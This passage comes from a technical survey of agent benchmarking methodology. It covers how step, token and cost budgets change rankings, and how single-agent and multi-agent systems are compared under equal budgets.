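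In the main ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.9 and used 83% of its allowed steps on average, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 50.2 and used 34%. If the researchers halved every limit without telling the agents, at least about two thirds of Opus's attempts would run out of steps, but probably far fewer of Doubao's. Doubao's lead would probably grow, partly because Opus would still be working to the original limit.

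### Limits on tokens and reasoning

Rankings of language models without tools also change with the budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) varied the number of tokens that models could use to answer questions, and the best model changed on all three benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3 70B led with limits of 256 to 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B overtook it at higher limits.

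A reversal like this can mean that one model reasons better at length, or just that it needs more tokens to reach an answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's answers but only 0.5% of Llama's. The researchers therefore also scored the finished answers alone, and the rankings at high budgets stayed the same.

Changing the budget can also change the size of a lead without reversing it. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 161 agent tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

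| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% | 25.5 points |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% | 27.3 |
| High | 60.2% | 55.9% | 4.3 |

GPT-5.4 leads at every effort level, but its lead over Gemini is large at low effort and shrinks to seven tasks at high effort.

### Agents that know their budget

A higher limit helps only if the agent uses it. Liu and colleagues tested a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro under different call limits on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. They also tested a version that received a running count of the calls it had used and had left.

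| Version | Limit for each tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 calls | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain agent | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Plain agent | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| Agent with running count | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Increasing the limit tenfold raised the plain agent's accuracy by only 2.3 points, because the agent stopped after about 14 searches on average. The agent with the running count did as well with a limit of 10 as the plain agent did with 100, and cost about a third less.

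Even the plain agent's small gain may be partly luck. With a limit of 30 searches, it ran out on only 9.2% of questions. If the whole 2.1-point gain from raising the limit to 100 came from those questions, the extra searches must have turned about 23% of them from failures into successes, which is nearly twice the agent's success rate on the whole benchmark.

The limit had a much larger effect in the same researchers' coding experiment on SWE-bench Verified, where the plain agent often ran out of calls. The running count helped less at a higher limit than it did at 50 calls.

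| Limit on tool calls | Plain agent | Agent with running count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.6 points |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested | |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 7.0 |

Raising the limit from 50 to 70 added 26 points to the plain agent's score, although the agent made only about eight more calls per task on average. Many of its attempts at the lower limit must have been close to success when they ended.

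An equal limit can favour one design if the agents aren't told about it. Suppose scaffold A usually finishes in 45 calls, and scaffold B usually takes 60 because it runs more tests before submitting. With an unannounced limit of 50, A will probably win easily. With a limit of 70, B's extra tests may put it ahead. If both agents are told they have 50 calls, B can skip some of its tests, and the comparison at 50 becomes much more informative. The same problem arises if only one scaffold counts its calls, because the other then runs as if the limit were unannounced.

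It is less clear that knowing the remaining budget caused Liu and colleagues' gains. Their prompt also advised the search agent to send three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remained, and to narrow down to a single focused query once less than 30% was left. An agent might benefit from that advice even if the budget figures it received were wrong.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) notes that earlier cost-aware evaluations never randomly assigned budgets or knowledge of them. It proposes a placebo-controlled experiment on coding agents to separate the effect of an enforced limit from the effect of knowing about it. For Liu and colleagues' prompt, a good placebo would be the same advice without the real count. Until someone runs that comparison, their results support telling agents about the budget and how to use it, but don't show that the number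 alone is enough.

### Simple retries on HumanEval

Comparing agents without considering their costs can be very misleading, as "AI Agents That Matter" showed in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues reran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that today's models solve easily. Reflexion wrote comments on its failed attempts before trying again, LDB debugged its code step by step, and LATS searched through a tree of possible solutions.

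The researchers compared these agents with three simple strategies. "Retry" called the model up to five times, stopping once the code passed the problem's example tests. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of one run |
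|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. The papers that introduced these agents had not compared them with retrying, so readers credited reflection, debugging and search with gains that a loop of a few lines of code could match. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with older versions of the models and got similar results.

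Retrying worked so well because HumanEval supplies example tests, which let an agent recognise most of its failures. It would help less on tasks without such a check. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that planning and reflection may be useful on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench. Their experiment leaves open whether elaborate designs help, but it shows that an elaborate agent's score isn't evidence for its design until it has been compared with the score of a simple agent run on the same budget.

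### Accuracy–cost frontiers

Plotting accuracy against cost makes such comparisons easier. An agent is on the accuracy–cost frontier (or Pareto frontier) if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the HumanEval table, Reflexion is off the frontier because warming is cheaper and more accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter definition that also allows mixtures of agents. If a user sends each task to agent A with probability p and to agent B otherwise, the expected results are

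cost = p × C_A + (1 − p) × C_B

accuracy = p × S_A + (1 − p) × S_B

A single call to GPT-4 fails this stricter test, even though no other agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. Using warming for 76% of problems and escalation for the rest would cost the same $1.93 but score 91.2% instead of 89.6%.

The 2025 Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied this method to nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000. Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model tested, was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth as much, was on it for seven. A higher reasoning setting also gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

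A very cheap model can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, because nothing else costs so little. On ScienceAgentBench, a data analysis benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A buyer has to decide whether the extra three points are worth the money and whether they are real, since few benchmarks can reliably detect a difference that small.

The frontier also depends on whether usage is measured in dollars or tokens. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Dollar prices also change quickly. For example, the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Token counts don't change with prices, so they are better for lasting comparisons of designs, but a buyer needs current prices.

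An agent's average cost on a benchmark can also be a poor guide to what a buyer will pay. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) notes that coding agents may repeatedly inspect files, change their patches and run tests, so their cost depends on the task and the scaffold. Developers should therefore publish the token count for each task as well as the total cost.

The number of tasks a user expects to run also matters, because some agents are expensive to set up. In one of the 2024 experiments, Kapoor and colleagues spent $2.71 finding a shorter prompt for a question-answering agent, which cut its running cost from 38 to 17 cents per 100 questions with no loss of accuracy. A standard method of choosing the prompt cost only 3 cents to set up, so the shorter prompt is cheaper overall only after about 1,300 questions.

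### Area under the curve

Some researchers reduce the whole curve to a single number, the area under it. With scores S₁ to S_k at limits b₁ to b_k, straight lines between the points give

area = Σ (bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ) × (Sᵢ + Sᵢ₊₁) / 2

Dividing by b_k − b₁ turns this into an average score over the range of budgets.

This average depends on how the researcher measures the budget. Suppose agent A scores 40%, 45% and 47% at limits of 10, 30 and 100 calls, and agent B scores 25%, 45% and 55%. On an ordinary scale, B averages 46.7% and A 45.2%, because most of the range lies between 30 and 100 calls, where B is ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the budget counts equally, A averages 44.3% and B 42.8%. Both scales are valid, but choosing one means deciding which budgets matter most.

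*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) reports the area together with scores at individual cost limits, which show differences that the area can hide. On HumanEval, the paper's system, also called AgentBalance, leads a rival system, G-Designer, at three of four cost limits and trails by 0.06 points at the highest limit, yet G-Designer has the slightly larger area.

Their results for the four rival systems under time limits show how often the order can change. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the best of the four rivals in bold.

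| Time limit | AgentPrune | AgentDropout | G-Designer | MasRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 32.58% | 39.50% | **59.69%** | 51.59% |
| Second | 71.25% | **81.92%** | 74.34% | 81.13% |
| Third | 82.21% | 82.79% | 82.11% | **83.15%** |
| Longest | **87.52%** | 84.93% | 86.61% | 84.97% |

Each rival ranks first at one of the limits. The differences at the third limit are small enough to be chance, but it is hard to explain by chance why G-Designer leads AgentDropout by 20 points at the shortest limit and trails it by nearly 8 at the next.

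AgentBalance beats all four at every time limit, but the choice of limits may have helped it. On all three benchmarks, its scores at the four time limits are identical to its scores at the four cost limits. This suggests that the same four versions of AgentBalance produced both sets of scores, and perhaps that Cai and colleagues set the limits to fit those versions. That would give AgentBalance an advantage over rivals whose nearest version slightly exceeds a limit.

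### Choosing the limits in advance

Researchers should choose the budget limits before they see any test results. They can run each agent on development tasks with a generous limit and record how much it uses. They can then set the lowest limit so that most attempts would reach it and the highest so that almost none would. The limits in between can increase by a constant factor, as in 25, 50, 100 and 200 calls, because the first extra calls usually help more than later ones.

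A budget limit needs a separate trial with each agent and model, because a limit that looks generous for one can restrict another. On BrowseComp, a limit of 50 searches stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14.2%.

Choosing which budget limit to report after the test inflates the gain in the same way as choosing the best of several variants. Suppose two equally good agents each run once at each of four limits, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run. A team that publishes only the result most favourable to the new agent will report a lead of about 2.2 points on average, even though the agents are equally good.

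Agents that are told their budget need separate runs at each budget size, because they may plan differently from the first step. For agents that aren't told, it is enough to run them at the largest budget and score what they had done by the time they reached each smaller one. The scores on the resulting curve come from the same runs, so their random errors are correlated, and a smooth curve isn't evidence that the scores are precise.

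### A whole curve or one realistic limit

A curve of score against budget is better evidence than a single score for a claim about design. If scaffold A beats scaffold B at every limit from 25 to 200 calls, its lead doesn't depend on which limit in that range was chosen. If the curves cross, they show the budget at which the ranking changes, which a single score can't show. A curve also stays useful when prices fall, because readers can look up the result for a larger budget they can now afford.

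Testing at one budget limit makes more sense for a buyer who knows how the agent will be used. A company that will pay at most 20 cents per support request gains little from scores at 2 cents or 2 dollars. Developers can also tune their agents properly for one announced limit, whereas few have time to tune for five. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* adds that a buyer has one budget for testing the candidates and another for running the winner, and testing at irrelevant limits uses up the testing budget.

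Comparing agents at several budget limits takes many more runs than comparing them at one, if each comparison is to be equally precise. On SWE-bench Verified, nine runs per agent at a single limit are enough to detect a 2-point difference. Split across three limits, the same nine runs can detect only a 3.4-point difference at each. Averaging over the three limits recovers the lost precision, but only for the claim that one agent is better on average across them.

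A reasonable compromise is to do most of the runs at the limit that matches actual use, and a few at half and double that limit. If the difference between the agents stays about the same, the exact limit matters little. In Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, 20 extra calls cut the lead from 18.6 points to 7.0. A change that large would mean that the result holds only for the limit at which it was measured.

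## One agent against several under equal budgets

Researchers disagree about whether several language-model agents working together do better than one. A team of agents usually makes many more model calls, so a higher score may come from the extra calls rather than the teamwork. Studies that control for this with equal budgets have reached different answers, partly because they equalized different resources.

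### A vote among independent answers

The simplest way for one model to use extra calls is self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times independently, and a program takes the most common answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five answers is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one and hurts on the others. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a name, so it doesn't work directly for reports or code changes.

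In a debate, several agents answer independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. The first round of a five-agent debate therefore contains five independent answers. Taking a vote on those five takes less compute than finishing the debate, and comparing the vote's result with the debate's shows what the discussion added.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, makes this comparison with results from a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li. Across 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate among five agents over two rounds 71.5%. The debate's lead over a single answer splits into two parts:

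debate − single = (vote − single) + (debate − vote)

Having five answers raised accuracy by 7.6 points and discussing them lowered it by 3.1, for a net gain of 4.5 points (differences were calculated before rounding). A paper that compared the debate only with a single answer would have reported a 4.5-point gain from multi-agent debate.

The vote also used half as many model calls as the debate. A vote with the debate's full budget could include more answers and might score higher, so the 3.1-point loss is probably an overestimate of how much discussion helped.

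### How many answers cost as much as a debate

Suppose K agents debate for T rounds. In each round, every agent reads a prompt of c tokens and writes an answer of ℓ tokens. From the second round on, it also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1 agents. The whole debate then uses

KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

tokens. One independent answer uses c + ℓ, so dividing by that gives the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as the debate:

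k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

For five agents and two rounds, k = 10 + 20r. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 600, r is 0.75 and the debate uses as many tokens as 25 independent answers. If the prompt has 600 tokens and each answer has 200, r is 0.25 and the debate uses as many tokens as 15 independent answers. In both cases, a baseline with five votes uses far fewer tokens than the debate.

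The number changes again if the budget is in money. The formula counts tokens the model reads and tokens it writes equally, but providers usually charge less for the tokens it reads. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the debate with long answers costs the same as about 14 independent answers instead of 25.

### What a win over each baseline can show

PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, is a set of rules for such comparisons. It covers six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to external tools or checkers. Before seeing any results, researchers declare which resources they intend to match. They also state whether each resource was equal by design, approximately equal, measured but unequal, or not reported.

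Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts single-agent baselines into four kinds.

| Baseline | What the single agent does | What a team's win leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Answers once | Whether extra samples or extra thinking would do as well |
| Sampled | Answers several times, usually with a vote | Whether the team had more tokens, time or money |
| Resource-matched | Works under the same limit on a named resource | Whether other resources differed |
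| Frontier | Runs at many budgets, giving a curve of accuracy against cost | Whether resources not on the curve differed |

A result supports a gain from using a team of agents only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. To rule out a gain, a baseline that used no more than the team has to score at least as high. If the team beats a baseline that used less, or loses to one that used more, the comparison doesn't show which would do better on an equal budget. In the study by Choi, Zhu and Li, the vote used less than the debate and scored higher, which counts against the debate on every resource the two share.

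This rule lets us compare two very different systems without making them use exactly the same budget. It applies to true success rates, though, so a team's measured win or loss still needs a significance test.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the framework to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies reported both a single-pass and a sampled baseline, which allowed 318 direct comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

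Only 15 of these 53 gains over a single pass exceeded 1.96 standard errors, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' results. The other 38 could have been due to chance even before the baseline changed. In 195 of the 318 comparisons, the teams failed to beat a single pass at all, although it was the easiest possible baseline to beat.

On average, the teams scored 5.1 points below sampled baselines and 1.2 points below resource-matched ones. These averages don't estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies are skeptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The resource-matched average comes from only two studies, both described below. But papers that introduce a new method can be biased the other way. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its original paper and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

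Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 answers got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The estimated difference between debate and voting is −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so debate could still have a modest benefit. Debate ended with all five copies agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

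In a second task, the agents had a reason to talk because each saw only part of the evidence. All five saw four facts that favored a wrong option, and each also saw two of the six facts that favored the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among 30 answers based on partial evidence scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. A comparison with equal budgets can still be uninformative if the baseline is bad enough. Debate's gain here was large, but it has no practical value, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. A debate in which every message came from an unrelated question scored 24.8%, and one call with all the evidence scored 92.5% using 777 tokens.

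The framework ends in a checklist of seven things to report:

1. The kind of baseline, how it works, and which resource was matched.
2. All six resources for both systems, with unmeasured ones left blank.
3. Every token, including system prompts, repeated histories and messages that route work between agents.
4. Whether the baseline used more or less of each declared resource than the team.
5. The difference from the single-agent curve at the same cost, with its interval.
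6. How the evidence was divided, whether both sides had the same tools and checkers, and which models and random seeds they used.
7. The computation spent on finding the team's design, including designs that failed.

Reporting a vote on the debate's first-round answers is useful and needs no new model calls. In the experiment with Llama, stopping after the first round would have saved 78% of the tokens and changed accuracy by −0.8 points, with an interval from −5.1 to +3.4.

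### An argument from information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. The team produces M from C, so the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, gives

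I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The lowest possible error rate with the full context C is no higher than with the messages M. An agent with the full context could write the same messages itself, apply any rule for answering from them, and do as well as an agent that sees only the messages. It might also find a better rule that uses what the messages left out.

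The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook facts in long texts and lose track of what matters. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context, which contains only what the agent uses. The inequality doesn't determine whether the degraded context or the messages between agents hold more information, so a well-organized team could outperform the single agent.

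Another difficulty is that a model can have all the information it needs and still fail to work out the answer. The problem 4,817 × 3,962 contains everything needed to find the product, but a model may get it wrong unless it writes out the steps. The inequality also applies to an agent's own written reasoning, which can't add information to the question either, yet reasoning clearly improves answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem for agents that all see the same evidence, and concludes that it doesn't show whether debate or voting is better when both use the same number of tokens. The theory explains why messages can be harmful, but only experiments can show which system does better with a limited model and a limited budget.

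### Results at equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela tested four models on FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agents had no tools. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which don't include prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each team divided it among its members.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two benchmarks. "Sequential" agents carry out a plan one step at a time, and in the "ensemble" a judge chooses among independent answers.

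| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

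From 500 tokens upward, the single agent has the highest average score. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 points at moderate budgets and shrinks to 0.3 at the largest cap. With plenty of thinking tokens, most designs score about the same.

The systems had equal caps on thinking tokens but didn't use equal amounts, and the single agent usually stopped well short of its cap. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES and a cap of 10,000, the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens, debate 4,061 and the ensemble 5,571. The single agent scored 26.3%, the same as the ensemble and higher than debate's 24.0%. This makes the result stronger, since the single agent used less than a third as many thinking tokens as either team.

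The published confidence intervals are much too narrow for a claim about other questions. For Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, the single agent scores 27.1% with an interval from 26.8% to 27.6%, but with 1,175 questions, sampling error alone is about ±2.5 points. Tran and Kiela's error analysis supports a better test. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone answered 96 questions correctly and the sequential team alone answered 60 (p ≈ 0.005). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the split was 124 to 72 (p < 0.001). The single agent's lead over the sequential team is real on these questions, but its lead over debate is often too small to establish.

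The main exceptions involve the two Gemini models, which account for most of debate's 8-point lead at the 100-token cap. The cap didn't work properly for these models. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% alone and 65.4% in the sequential team. Google's API reported an average of 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 281 for the team, more than three times as many under a supposedly equal limit.

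Google describes its thinking budget as a guide, not a strict limit. Reported token counts are also hard to check. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 10,000 tokens, the API reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. They interpret this as the API overstating the count. The visible text could instead be a summary of longer reasoning, in which case the reported count could be right. They could not verify either number, so they compared systems by the budget they requested.

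Debate also beat the standard single agent at every token cap with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At the 5,000-token cap, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, but debate used about three times as many reported tokens. Adding a few lines of instructions to look for ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering raised the single agent's score to 45.5%. Most of debate's lead could therefore come from getting Gemini to think more.

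Tran and Kiela tested the premise that the model uses its context perfectly by damaging its reasoning before it gave an answer. Without damage, Qwen3-30B scored 26.0% alone and 22.9% in the sequential team. When they replaced 70% of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the single agent fell to 20.0% and the team stayed at 22.5%. The team also beat the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted 70% or added irrelevant sentences. The prediction therefore holds for some kinds of damage. But random tokens are a poor imitation of what happens in a long document, so it is unclear how often context use on real tasks is poor enough for a team to win.

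### Teams that use tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that involve using tools, where agents can divide up the work. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their results without checking them against each other. Centralized agents report to a coordinator, decentralized agents debate with each other, and hybrid teams do both. The study covered 260 configurations, with up to nine models on six benchmarks.

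| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team's relative change | Worst team's relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
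| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The +80.8% on Finance Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points, and the −70.0% on PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%, or 40 points. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from 20 tasks per configuration, so each configuration's score is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

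Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to the structure of the tasks. A single agent crafting a diorite wall in PlanCraft looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was needed. In financial research, by contrast, one agent can read company filings while others look into news and operations.

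Most of the centralized team's gain on the financial benchmark also appeared in the independent teams, where agents worked separately and a final step combined their findings. The independent teams had the smallest gain on that benchmark, 57% or about 20 points, compared with 28 points for the centralized team. Coordination may have added the other 8 points.

The comparison may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total iterations, giving a single agent more rounds than each member of a team. They say total reasoning tokens were also matched, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the teams between 11.4 and 44.3. Kim and colleagues also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for hybrid teams, although the two had almost the same success rate. These figures imply that hybrid teams used nearly five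 times as many tokens.

If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against them. Their gains on Finance Agent are harder to interpret, because a single agent with the same number of tokens might have closed part of the gap, and none of these studies included that comparison.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success rates from the language model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination. One term, with a coefficient of −0.236, represents the idea that extra agents help less where a single agent already does well. From this term, they estimate that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks.

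A declining benefit is plausible, but the 45% threshold is weakly supported. It comes from dividing 0.040, the estimated effect of adding agents at an average single-agent score, by 0.236. The 95% interval for that effect runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to almost 0.7 above it.

The paper calls this declining benefit its most robust finding because a coefficient stayed significant after corrections for multiple tests and for grouping by benchmark. But that coefficient is the overall effect of the single agent's score, which is positive and mainly shows that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. The term for the declining benefit did not stay significant after Holm's correction.

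Chance can also produce this pattern. If a single agent scores unusually well on 20 tasks by luck, the teams on the same benchmark will probably score lower, even if teamwork has no effect. The rule also has exceptions in both directions. Decentralized teams gained on Workbench, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, while no team gained much on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

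The statistical model had a cross-validated R² of 0.373 on configurations left out of the fit. A simpler version with only capability, tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added little. The full model picked the best design for 87% of left-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. It had trouble predicting scores when Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, so it describes these tasks better than it predicts results on new ones.

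### Equal step limits with no cap on total tokens

In their ten-benchmark experiment, Fu and colleagues also compared the single agent with five multi-agent workflows other than EvoAgent. They ran each system three times with GPT-4.1. Each execution of an agent could take up to 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper, but a workflow could start as many executions as its design required and had no limit on its total tokens. The last column shows the result of applying the PACE rule to tokens, using the pooled results.

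| Workflow | Accuracy | Difference from single agent | Tokens relative to single agent | Multi-agent gain at equal tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | +3.05 points | 1.27 times | Undetermined |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | −1.71 | 4.34 | Evidence against |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | −1.96 | 1.39 | Evidence against |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | −7.33 | 0.36 | Undetermined |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | −8.06 | 0.33 | Undetermined |
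| AutoGen | 67.89% | −8.76 | 0.49 | Undetermined |

Five workflows scored lower than the single agent, but the three furthest behind used less than half as many tokens and might have done better with more. The other two, ChatEval and LLM-Debate, used more tokens than the single agent.

EvoAgent beat the single agent overall but used more tokens, so the pooled figures can't separate the effect of its design from that of its larger budget. On three benchmarks, however, it won with fewer tokens. These were BBH, where it led by 16 points with a third fewer tokens, and the reading benchmarks DROP and HotpotQA. It lost on the mathematics benchmark MATH despite using three times as many tokens as the single agent.

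These wins don't show that EvoAgent would beat a simple vote, because Fu and colleagues didn't compare it with self-consistency. For each question, EvoAgent starts with three differently worded prompts, creates up to 13 more by combining and changing them, and ranks the resulting candidates by how well their answers agree. A model then merges the answers of five candidates. This is close to self-consistency with varied prompts. Surprisingly, EvoAgent used fewer tokens than one agent on some benchmarks, despite running so many candidates. The single agent may have wasted many steps, or some of EvoAgent's usage may be missing from the records.

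The results varied by task and model. On GAIA, EvoAgent used 3.4 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored about a point lower. Jarvis scored highest there with GPT-4.1 and used 28% fewer tokens, though its lead was only borderline statistically significant. With Qwen3-32B, all six workflows scored below the single agent on GAIA.

### Why the studies differ

Despite their different methods, all four studies found that adding agents often fails to help and can seriously hurt performance. None found a team design that was best in every setting.

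| Study | Tasks | What was equal | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment | Multiple-choice questions, and puzzles with divided evidence | Total tokens, as nearly as possible | A vote |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions that combine several facts, without tools | Cap on thinking tokens | One pass |
| Kim and colleagues | Longer tasks with tools | Maximum total iterations | One agent in a loop |
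| Fu and colleagues | Mostly short questions and coding problems | Step limit per execution | One agent in a loop |

The largest differences come from the tasks. When every agent sees the same short question, extra agents have no new facts to contribute. In financial research, agents working in parallel can open documents that a single agent wouldn't have time for. Working in parallel helps much less when each action depends on the previous one, as in PlanCraft.

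The choice of resource explains why independent answers did well in one study and poorly in another. In the data from Choi, Zhu and Li, four full-length answers were added to the first, and voting raised the score by 7.6 points. Tran and Kiela's ensemble had to divide a fixed number of thinking tokens among its members. With 1,000 tokens in total, each member had too few to reason well, and the ensemble scored 8.5 points below the single agent. With 10,000 tokens, the two were nearly equal. Whether several short attempts beat one long attempt depends on how much thinking a question needs, so the studies don't contradict each other.

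Accuracy before any discussion matters too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a simple model in which each round corrects a wrong answer with probability u and spoils a right one with probability v. If a share p of the answers are right at the start, the round changes accuracy by

(1 − p)u − pv

which is negative whenever p is greater than u / (u + v).

A case study by Fu and colleagues provides numbers for this formula by following ChatEval's answers to 371 grade-school mathematics problems. The first agent got 350 right, but 36 of these were wrong in the final output. It got 21 wrong, and 6 of these were corrected. Treating the whole workflow as one round gives u = 29%, v = 10% and a break-even accuracy of 74%. The first agent's accuracy was above this, at 94%, and the final output's accuracy was only 86%. In one case, the first agent and every later recorded agent message had the correct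 answer, 12, but the final output was 10.

This helps explain why the threshold for adding agents should vary. A team that can check answers reliably, such as by running tests on code, can correct many errors and spoil few right answers, so it can improve even on a high starting score, while a team that tends to follow its most confident member may lose accuracy even when the starting score is much lower. But a fair comparison has to give the single agent the same tests, since it could use them to check its own attempts.

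None of these comparisons held elapsed time equal, although speed is the clearest advantage of parallel agents. Five agents searching at once may finish well before one agent that makes the same searches in turn. A user who needs an answer in two minutes might reasonably choose the five agents, even if one agent would do as well for the same money in ten minutes.

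## Unequal machines, infrastructure failures and missing runs

An agent's speed depends partly on its machine and on the service that runs its model. Both can also affect its score if the tasks involve installing software, running programs or meeting a deadline. Two teams can therefore get different scores for the same agent system on the same tasks because one rented larger machines or ran its tests when the service was less busy.

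### How memory, processors and networks affect a score

Coding benchmarks usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment that gets a share of a larger machine. The operator can set a guaranteed amount of memory, which the machine reserves for the container, and a hard limit, above which the machine kills the container. If both are 4 GB, a program that needs slightly more for half a second ends the whole attempt.

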